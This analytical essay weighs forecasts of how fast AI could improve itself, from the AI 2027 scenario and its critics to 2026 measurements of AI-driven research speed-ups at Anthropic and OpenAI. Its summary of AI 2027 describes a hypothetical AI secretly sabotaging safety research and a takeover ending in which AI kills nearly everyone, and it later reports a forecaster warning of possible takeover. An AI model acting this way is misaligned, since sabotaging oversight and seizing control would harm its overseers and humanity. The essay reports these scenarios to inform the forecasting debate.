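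| January 2027 | Nearly matches the best research engineers, but has weaker judgement about what to study | 3 |
| March 2027 | Superhuman coder: does the best programmer's job faster and cheaply | 4 |
| June 2027 | Leaves most human researchers with nothing useful to add | 10 |
| August 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher: does the best researcher's whole job, faster and cheaply | 25 |
| September 2027 | A single copy is better at AI research than any person | 50 |
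| November 2027 | Superintelligent AI researcher: vastly better than the best human researcher | 250 |
| December 2027 | Superintelligence: much better than the best person at every mental task | 2,000 |

The last two multipliers come from a technical supplement, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), which gives the superhuman coder 5 instead of 4.

In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of its AI, which can do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers at 30 times normal speed, but research goes only four times as fast. As with Häggström's word processors, the limit is the work that AI doesn't speed up, which here is choosing experiments, waiting for them and interpreting the results. If programming took up three-quarters of the time and became 100 times faster, the whole process would go just under four times as fast. By September the AI researchers think so quickly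 that a year of their time passes every week, but they have to wait for computing power to test their ideas.

Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's model in February 2027, and the theft makes both governments less willing to slow down. The company's staff then find signs that their AI is sabotaging safety research. The story has two endings. In one, the company carries on, and by 2030 AI systems control almost everything and kill nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, a committee of officials and executives votes to slow down, and the company builds an AI that shares its goals. Lifland told AXRP that the team had tried to write an ending in which people had plenty of time to make AI safe, but couldn't make the politics realistic. People therefore need some luck in the happier ending.

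### Where the one-year takeoff comes from

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the length of the takeoff by guessing how long human researchers with a fixed supply of chips would need to get from each milestone to the next, and then how much AI would speed them up. Their middle estimates without AI's help are about 4 years from the superhuman coder to the superhuman researcher, another 19 years to the superintelligent researcher and another 95 years to superintelligence, or 118 years in all.

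Suppose the multiplier rises by a constant percentage with each unit of work, from 5 to 25 in the first stage, to 250 in the second and to 2,000 in the third. The stages then take about five, three and a half, and two months. Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation, which also accounts for their uncertainty, gives a median of about a year.

Most of the compression comes from the rising multiplier. If it stayed at 25, the same work would take nearly five years, and if it stayed at 5, almost 24 years. The figure of 25 is based mainly on surveys that asked AI researchers about hypothetical situations. The forecast's 80% interval for the last stage runs from 2.4 to a million years of human work, and its 80% interval for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100. In December 2025 the authors added a note that the forecast relies substantially on intuition because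 there is too little evidence. "About a year" is the middle of a very wide range, and the detail of the story makes it look more certain than it is.

### Dates that moved in both directions

The authors considered 2027 the most likely year, but most of them thought a later date more likely than not. Many readers still took it as a firm prediction. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was about a one-in-five chance that events would move even faster. The two main forecasters have since changed their estimates several times.

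| Published | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI that beats top experts: 2028 | Superhuman coder: 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder: late 2029 | Automated Coder: early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder: mid-2028 | Automated Coder: mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: probably 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher: probably 2027 |

The Automated Coder, from which the group now measures takeoff, is a slightly easier milestone than the superhuman coder.

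The first revision followed criticism of the team's timelines model. Lifland accepted several specific objections, including some from the pseudonymous critic titotal, but not the view that such exercises have little value. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) moved the predicted date for full coding automation three to five years later. A large part of the change came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that point.

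Then the forecast dates moved earlier again. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo and Lifland explained that AI had improved at programming faster than they expected. They had assumed that the length of task AI could complete doubled every five and a half months, and now thought it doubled every four or four and a half.

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead preferred a different method. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) extrapolates uplift, which is how much faster people work with AI than without it. Kokotajlo guessed that programmers at leading companies were twice as fast with AI, that the gain (uplift minus one) doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold uplift. The gain would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would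 arrive in spring 2028.

The date depends heavily on how much AI already speeds up programmers, which nobody knows well. If it makes them four times as fast, as Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey, the same calculation gives autumn 2027. If it makes them only 4% faster, roughly the lowest figure Kokotajlo considered possible, the calculation gives 2030. The AI Futures Project was somewhat encouraged that two other methods, based on revenue and on task length, gave similar dates. But the forecasters chose the inputs for all three, so the agreement is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be.

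The story also contained enough numbers for its authors to grade it. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the takeoff would last about a year and a half instead of one, from late 2027 to mid-2029. By August, with more data, they put the pace at 70% to 90%. The scenario wrongly predicted that China's government would merge the country's AI projects in the summer of 2026.

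In November, the forecasters moved their dates earlier again after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) said that if METR was right, AI's effect on research speed was five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, research speed had been one of the measures on which reality was furthest behind the scenario. METR's plausible range went as low as 1.3 times the old pace, which would still leave reality behind the scenario.

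These revisions changed the expected start of the takeoff much more than its expected length. In the AXRP interview, Lifland gave a median of two years from Automated Coder to superintelligence, and about a one-in-five chance that it would take more than ten. The August model also included the time a company needs to train a new system before it benefits from better algorithms, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. All the forecasts since August assume that nobody deliberately slows down.

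### Fast invention, slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the best-known alternative to *AI 2027*, in the same month. It distinguishes between inventing a method, developing products that use it, and adopting those products. Adoption depends on how quickly people, organisations and laws change. Factories, for example, took decades to benefit much from electric motors because owners first had to rearrange their buildings and retrain their workers.

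Self-driving cars show how this can slow the technology itself. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, mastered chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve through repeated practice, but they have taken decades to develop because developers can't let a car crash millions of times on public roads. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* makes a similar argument, listing court cases, old computer systems and political opposition among the things that delay automation, however good the models become.

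*AI 2027* implicitly replies that AI research can happen inside one company, on its own computers. In the scenario, OpenBrain doesn't need hospitals or law firms to adopt its systems before it uses them to build better ones, and by the time outside customers matter, the AI is already far more capable. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore strong against forecasts of sudden economic growth but weaker against forecasts of sudden progress in the laboratory. It would also apply to the laboratory if research AI had to learn a lot from the outside world.

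The two camps later published a joint statement agreeing that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built a much stronger, fully general system, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad. They still disagreed about whether such a system was likely to be built soon.

### Lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, accepts that AI already helps to build AI but expects losses in the process to limit the gains. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published on Interconnects, he predicts that progress will look more linear than exponential.

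- AI agents are good at improving a single score, but a leading model has to do many things well at once. Lambert estimates that more than 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance. When he was a graduate student, between 2017 and 2022, researchers had high hopes for software that automatically searched for better model designs, but it never changed his job.
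- Extra agents help less and less. A researcher gains a lot from running three or four at once, and some can make good use of 30 or 40. Few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Since the agents are copies of similar models, they also tend to suggest similar ideas.
- Executives decide which teams get computing power. They are unlikely to give an AI free use of chips worth billions of dollars.

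The second objection assumes that a person hands out the work. In *AI 2027*, AI systems organized into divisions manage other AI systems. Lambert expects them to run into the same problem. That is plausible, but the limit would then depend on how well AI can plan research, which keeps improving. One reader of his essay also disputed the first objection, arguing that AI could generate almost unlimited training data in mathematics and programming.

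Lambert also doubted that AI would find the next big idea rather than refine existing ones. AI's results in mathematics during 2026 make that harder to defend as a general claim. They are weaker evidence about AI research, where testing a new idea may be much harder than checking a proof.

### The data that nobody has recorded

AI systems learn from examples, but many of the skills involved in building AI have never been written down. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Tom Reed, a former researcher at the policy institute GovAI, lists skills such as choosing promising experiments, coordinating dozens of projects and manufacturing chips. He imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and describing their work aloud. In this scenario, developers would need months of recordings to begin, their first attempt would fail, and they would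 have to learn how to use the new kind of data. He argues that such delays could lengthen a takeoff by several years.

Companies already face a version of this problem. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds environments where AI models learn by trial and error. He needs specialists in attacking models to design exercises that teach models to resist attacks, but few are available to hire. He says rushing the work would "just produce slop".

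Tom Davidson, the takeoff modeller, replied that AI could become able to learn from less data. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to drive a car, a tiny fraction of what self-driving systems have used, so much more efficient learning must be possible. Automated researchers might discover how by testing methods in digital environments and then using a small amount of real data to confirm that the methods work elsewhere. Companies are also spending billions of dollars a year on data, and Davidson expects money to solve much of the problem.

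The human example proves that efficient learning is possible, but not that AI will discover it within months. Reed thinks automated researchers will be worst at finding new approaches to learning. Even if he is right, the shortage delays a takeoff more than it rules one out, and both sides largely accept this. Their estimates differ by years or decades, which matters a lot to anyone trying to prepare.

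### Too weak to sustain itself

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam argued mainly that the feedback from AI improving itself is too weak to sustain the loop. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) estimated in September that it would have to be five to ten times stronger to do so. He also cited diminishing returns behind impressive headline figures, the exponential growth in resources that steady progress has required, and the absence of any visible acceleration. He still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology.

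Naam's estimate fits the finding by Cunningham and colleagues that the loop is still below the threshold, though they expect it to strengthen. His claim about acceleration was soon out of date, since METR's estimate for Anthropic came out about six weeks later. But one doubling in the pace of progress is compatible with his main argument, because AI could make research twice as fast and then stop adding speed, without causing an explosion.

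Noah Smith, the economics writer who published the essay, was agnostic and doubted that the answer mattered much in practice. He expected the AI of 2040 to look "godlike" either way. This underrates the importance of speed, because people could do much more to prepare by 2040 than in one year.

### A society instead of a single mind

James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas object to the idea that one machine will become superhuman by itself. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), they argue that intelligence has always been social. Human abilities grew through language, writing and institutions, which let many minds work together. Some AI models also seem to reason better when they produce something like a debate between points of view. The three writers therefore expect an intelligence explosion to resemble the growth of a city, with huge numbers of people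 and AI agents specialising and checking one another's work.

Hanson had made the related argument in 2008 that progress would come from a whole economy. But a society of agents need not be slow or open to everyone. OpenBrain's AI is itself a society of 300,000 copies, which all belong to one company and have much the same goals. The need for many independent people and organisations to cooperate is what would slow progress. The argument is more useful as advice about safety, because rules and rival institutions can restrain a society in ways that would not work on a single mind.

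### What researchers said in private

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers about these scenarios in August and September 2025 and published the results in March 2026. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four had recently left them. Nine were at universities, three at other companies and two at non-profits. Most expected AI to become an excellent programmer, then a collaborator, and finally to run research projects by itself.

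Company researchers mostly saw a clear path of gradual improvements, while university researchers more often expected major obstacles. One doctoral student doubted that language models could produce an idea that changes the direction of the field, partly because even experts can't recognise such ideas in advance. Only two of the 25 researchers clearly rejected the possibility of recursive self-improvement, but 16 mentioned technical reasons to doubt explosive growth.

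The two groups also work in different settings. Company researchers said their leaders encouraged discussion of an intelligence explosion. One participant said that in universities, a person who raised it risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Company staff see new systems early and remember how many past objections failed. They may also have joined because they already believed in rapid progress, and their employers benefit from investors' excitement. The split alone therefore doesn't show which group is right.

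Eighteen participants worried that automated research would amplify every other danger from AI, and 17 worried that institutions would fail to keep up. Six feared that whoever automated research first would gain lasting power over everyone else.

Many also expected secrecy. Of the 20 who gave a clear view, 10 thought companies would keep their best research AI to themselves, 4 expected public release and 6 thought it would depend on the company or the government. The study's abstract gives a higher figure, 17 of 25, for those who expected companies to increasingly reserve such systems for internal use. Participants pointed out that a company that sells its best model helps its rivals and uses chips it needs for research. But companies also need revenue to satisfy investors, and employees leak. Secrecy would undermine one of the main advantages of a gradual takeoff, because outsiders can't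 respond to warning signs they don't see.

Participants disagreed about whether governments should set "red lines" for self-improvement. One difficulty is defining self-improvement, since even a program that makes other programs run faster could count. Almost all favoured more openness about what companies are doing.

The study is better evidence of why people hold their opinions than of how common those opinions are. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, some of whom they found through papers on self-improvement, and recruited ten through personal contacts and recommendations. People who took the idea seriously were probably more likely to take part.

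### Forecasts at the end of 2026

By November 2026 several people had moved their forecasts earlier. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano, who had argued for a gradual takeoff, now foresaw very rapid progress and a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months. He called for a pause until safety and security improved. His new forecast doesn't contradict his earlier view, since the gradual takeoff he described also ended in explosive growth.

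*Is Recursive Self-Improvement now inevitable?* quotes an essay in which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated at least a 60% chance that AI would be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had been more sceptical. He had suspected that AI would need enormous amounts of expert data in every field, and earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he wrote that he now expected AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was the speed of progress in mathematics. That progress is good evidence that AI can do difficult intellectual work, but mathematics is among the fields least affected by data shortages and slow experiments.

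Ege Erdil, who has studied the returns to AI research, expected a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion Patel published on November 27, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. Erdil and Patel differ partly because they are forecasting different events, and an AI could match every expert years before machines do all the work in the economy. But Erdil thinks a very early explosion is unlikely, whereas the AI Futures Project expects the decisive step in 2027.

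Recent experience favours the people who expected rapid progress. The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The general public and superforecasters, who have unusually good records on other subjects, were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd himself had predicted that AI models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of the year, and they had reached 94% by September.

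Todd's comparison of predictions with results is a good reason to distrust forecasts that put powerful AI far away, and it suggests that company researchers judged near-term progress better than their critics did. But it is much weaker evidence about takeoff speed. It covers a fixed period, and a forecast for that period can be too low either because progress was faster than expected throughout or because it was accelerating.

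AI progress can outpace a forecast without accelerating. Suppose a forecaster expects AI's ability to double every year, but it rises eightfold in 18 months. It may have doubled every six months, or the three doublings may have taken about 7.8, 5.8 and 4.4 months, each three-quarters as long as the one before. The forecast is wrong by the same amount in both cases, but if the patterns continue, the next eightfold rise takes another 18 months in the first case and less than eight months in the second. To tell the two apart, researchers need to know how the pace changed during those 18 months and how much of the change came from AI's own work.

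## 2025 and 2026: what has been measured inside AI companies

For most of the takeoff debate, the only people who could measure how much AI speeds up AI research worked at AI companies, and they published very little. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to release figures on how their staff use AI, and METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic checking whether progress there had accelerated.

The evidence covers which tasks AI can do, how much of a company's work it does, how much time it saves, and how much faster AI itself improves. Only the last measures a takeoff directly, and the other three can rise sharply while AI's rate of improvement rises only a little. For example, if coding takes up 40% of a research team's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the team gets about 1.56 times as much done, because the other 60% of its work takes as long as before. If new algorithms depend equally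 on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments, they arrive 1.25 times as fast. If algorithms supply half of the improvement in AI and bigger training runs supply the rest, AI improves only about 12% faster.

### Tasks that AI can complete

METR's time horizon is the length of task at which an AI succeeds half the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports it for the company's own models: about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. METR then put Claude Mythos Preview, from the spring of 2026, at 16 hours or more. The time horizon used to double every seven months and now doubles roughly every four.

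METR could not give a more exact figure for Mythos Preview because it had run out of hard enough tasks. Most of the tasks in its original set took people eight hours or less, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes even the expanded set as nearly saturated. After the Opus 4.6 result, the newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that nobody could tell whether the latest acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. Anthropic's three examples don't settle that question either, since their figures rose more than twentyfold in the first year and only eightfold in the second.

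Even if AI progress has sped up, AI doing research need not be the cause. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of ability, including the time horizon, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. *METR Time Horizons* estimated that the time horizon had recently grown about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It forecast slower growth once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) took up a sizable share of developers' computing budgets. After that point, developers could no longer increase that share many times over.

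The tasks are also tidier than real work. METR (2026) noted that all the tasks in one of its main sets are self-contained, whereas most months-long jobs require people to work together. Automatic scoring also misses some faults. METR asked maintainers of several software projects to review code that had passed a standard benchmark's tests, and they would have rejected about half of it, according to a summary in METR's *Notes*.

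Some of Anthropic's own tests come closer to research. In one, Claude has to speed up a program that trains a small AI model as much as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the original program is, so a real training run would not speed up nearly as much.

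In another test, teams of Claude agents studied how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% after a combined 800 hours of work, which cost about $18,000. They designed all the experiments, but people chose the problem and how to score it. The method also didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

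Choosing what to work on is harder to test. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The trend suggests that Claude's judgement is improving, but not that it is better than a researcher's, because the first set included only moments when the researcher had chosen badly.

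### How much of the work AI does

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic approved for its main codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

The share of code written by AI is a poor measure of the pace of research. Compilers have produced almost all the world's machine code for decades, and programmers moved on to deciding what the code should do. Anthropic itself says the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines and not their value. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, argued in July that under standard economic assumptions the increase still implies that coding agents make each researcher more than twice as productive. In a simple case where code accounts for a third of a project's value and people can partly substitute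 it for other work, eight times as much code only doubles the output.

Anthropic later published a more direct measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude carries out with only high-level supervision from people. This share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The company released the figure with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and Campbell (2026) reported it in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Benjamin Todd extrapolated the data and projected that AI would lead most of Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and do nearly all of it by the end of that year. His extrapolation assumes that the remaining work is no harder to hand over than the first 26% was. Companies presumably automate the easiest work first, so later progress could be much slower.

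OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November, estimates agents' success rates on the research tasks that the company's staff give them. EconoTimes reports these estimates in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Time a person would need | Completed without help, March 2026 | Completed without help, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
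| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI's agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could handle at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. That fits METR's trend. But on METR's tests, the best model of the spring succeeded half the time on tasks of 16 hours, whereas OpenAI's agents still succeeded slightly less than half the time on tasks of two to four hours in October. The models differ, and OpenAI counts a task as a success only if nobody had to step in. Much of the gap probably arises because real projects are messier than tests.

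Success also varied by the kind of work. Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves a model to its users. If the hardest kinds of work determine the overall pace, as in Häggström's argument about word processors, the 46% average overstates how useful the agents are.

Both companies also report how long their agents run. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, the agents staff were using interactively ran for six hours for every hour an employee worked. At OpenAI's research organisation, agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) pointed out that this measures running time, not discoveries. The figure therefore includes time agents spend on bad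 ideas.

The agents' running time shows that the next limit is how much of their work people can review. Wilmers and colleagues calculated that even employees outside technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Many now build tools to monitor the agents and summarise their output instead. Anthropic has found the same problem in engineering, where people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

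OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) put the heaviest use at $23,000 a day. OpenAI pays much less than list price for its own models, but it probably wouldn't allow this much use if it thought the agents were useless.

### How much time it saves

Measuring how much time AI saves requires knowing how long the same work would have taken without it. METR ran the best-known experiment of this kind in 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks on projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but afterwards they still believed it had made them faster.

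METR found one reason when it gave a few of the same tasks to an agent working alone (METR, 2025). The agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a manual review. Someone still had to fix problems such as missing documentation or code that didn't suit the project.

METR's 2026 follow-up suggests that newer models speed developers up, but the experiment no longer works well enough to measure by how much. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and others left out the tasks on which they expected it to help most. Many also ran several agents at once, so the time they spent on any one task was not a reliable measure of their speed. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its raw data showed. The slowdown measured in 2025, though good evidence about the models of early 2025, is therefore poor evidence about today's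 models.

Without a working experiment, companies have relied on staff surveys. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams, and their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as with no AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because METR had found that developers overestimate such gains. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had used that earlier survey to argue that AI was not yet automating research, so unreliable surveys can mislead in either direction.

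"Four times as productive" can also mean several things. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, proposes a demanding definition. AI makes Anthropic's staff four times as productive if the company would be equally happy to keep its AI tools or to give up all AI and have every technical employee do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful.

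A large reported gain can easily fail this test. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. But Anthropic would not have assigned anyone to the job for four years, so the fixes were worth less to it than four years of an engineer's time.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

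METR skipped these intermediate steps and estimated how fast Anthropic's models themselves were improving. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on November 5. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores (including those of unreleased models), training runs, staff numbers and the use of AI.

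Their main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. They compared how fast the score had risen since October 2025 with its pace between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
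| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

At 1.9 times its old pace, Anthropic made nearly as much progress in one year as it would previously have made in two. The index rises by a fixed number of points each time a model's effective computing power multiplies by a given factor, so if that power had been tripling each year, doubling the pace would make it grow ninefold.

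METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI's contribution caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, though other factors probably played a part in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made progress about 1.8 times as fast. AI was still not making highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, but researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reported that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the following year.

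Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks. Anthropic said the material could help other AI developers move faster, which is a sensible reason, and METR was free to publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence left out. But the public has to rely on METR's judgment of what that evidence shows, and METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

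METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR disclosed that one member of its team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. It also disclosed that Anthropic had, halfway through, dropped a planned check on how the company divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR acknowledged that it might lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions.

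In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. The public statement was accurate, but a reader could reasonably have taken it to mean a speedup of 1.2 times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

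### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, estimated how much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons backwards from the models to the people:

1. AI improves through bigger training runs and through better algorithms. Training runs did not grow any faster than before, so algorithms have to account for the whole acceleration. If each had supplied half of past progress, algorithms must now be improving three times as fast. If algorithms had supplied two-thirds, they must be improving 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for doubt about the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it, Cotra uses a range of two to three.
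2. Better algorithms need both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and that more of one can partly make up for less of the other. Under this assumption, quadrupling the researchers' work doubles the progress, so the researchers must be working four to nine times as fast.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, and the human workforce is growing no faster than it used to. AI therefore has to help more and more just to keep progress at its new pace. After several months of this, Cotra puts the necessary uplift at about tenfold.

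The same assumptions illustrate the third step. Making algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast requires 6.25 times as much work from researchers. If the extra months of progress have made each new improvement 25% harder to find than it would otherwise be, the work required grows by a further factor of 1.56, to nearly ten times the original amount.

Cotra means that a researcher with AI does ten days' work in one, as if everything from typing to thinking went ten times as fast. Giving each researcher a team of ten would help much less, because people working in parallel get in each other's way.

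Cotra calls the tenfold figure very uncertain. It depends heavily on the second assumption, as the table shows. Each figure in the table is the uplift researchers would need before the third step.

| Weight of researchers' work, compared with experiments | Algorithms 2 times as fast | 2.5 times | 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 2.8 | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| One-half (Cotra) | 4 | 6.3 | 9 |
| One-third | 8 | 16 | 27 |

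The shares in the first step matter less. If algorithms supplied four-fifths of past progress, they would need to improve only 2.25 times as fast to double the overall pace. The uplift would then be about five with equal weights, and about eleven if researchers' work has a weight of one-third.

The calculation fails if extra work by researchers is a poor substitute for experiments. With the elasticity of 0.5 considered in the growth models, no amount of extra work can more than double the rate at which algorithms improve, so an increase of 2.5 times would be impossible. METR's finding, if it is right, is therefore evidence against the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments will limit AI research to modest gains. The main alternative explanation is that Anthropic gave its researchers much more computing power for experiments, which the published findings don't clearly rule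 out.

Cotra noticed that Anthropic's staff informally reported an uplift of about twelvefold, close to the calculated figure. This agreement is weaker support than it looks because METR had found staff reports to be the least reliable evidence, and the table's range is so wide that many different answers would have seemed to agree with it.

Cotra's most dramatic conclusion is that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR's public figures can't show whether it is compounding, because they compare one period with another. If Anthropic's pace had jumped to twice the old rate in October 2025 and stayed there, the company would have made two years' worth of progress in twelve months. The total would be the same if its pace had risen steadily over the year from the old rate to three times that rate. In the first case, the next year would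 bring two more years' worth of progress, and in the second, if the rise continued, it would bring four. Only the second case looks like the start of an intelligence explosion. METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck lies ahead somewhat favours the second case, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

### Other explanations for the doubling

The estimate of 1.9 could be too high because of the choice of tests. METR got 1.4 when it included models from every developer. It suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would be a reason to give the 1.4 less weight. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview's unusually large gain, raised nearly the opposite possibility, that Anthropic optimises its models more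 heavily for the tests it uses internally.

According to the same analysis, Mythos Preview might just be a much bigger model, in which case the jump would be temporary. This objection has weakened because METR reviewed Anthropic's training compute figures and was confident that faster growth in compute had not caused the acceleration.

Outsiders who see only released models would find it hard to detect the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) observed in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public scores could be read as a single jump at Mythos Preview, with the old trend on either side. With recent internal models included, the estimate rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 and a single jump no longer fitted the scores. Field and colleagues' interviewees had foreseen this problem of secrecy, in which evidence of acceleration appears first in systems that only the company can examine.

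Revenue reflects how useful customers find AI, but the combined revenue of AI companies can grow at an increasing rate without any one company speeding up. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it.

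The most important limit on METR's doubling is that it applies to well-specified tasks. The tests in the index have clear right answers, and models already score near the maximum on many of them. Developers can train a model on this kind of problem by trial and error. Anthropic's models could be improving twice as fast at such tasks but more slowly at choosing research directions or running a long project with other people, the skills AI would need to take over the rest of the research.

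### Discoveries outside the companies

If AI is speeding up research, the effect should eventually appear in public records of what people discover. In August 2026 Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush collected every data series they could find on software flaws, mathematics and algorithms, and checked whether any had started to rise faster around January 2026. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) describes three very different results.

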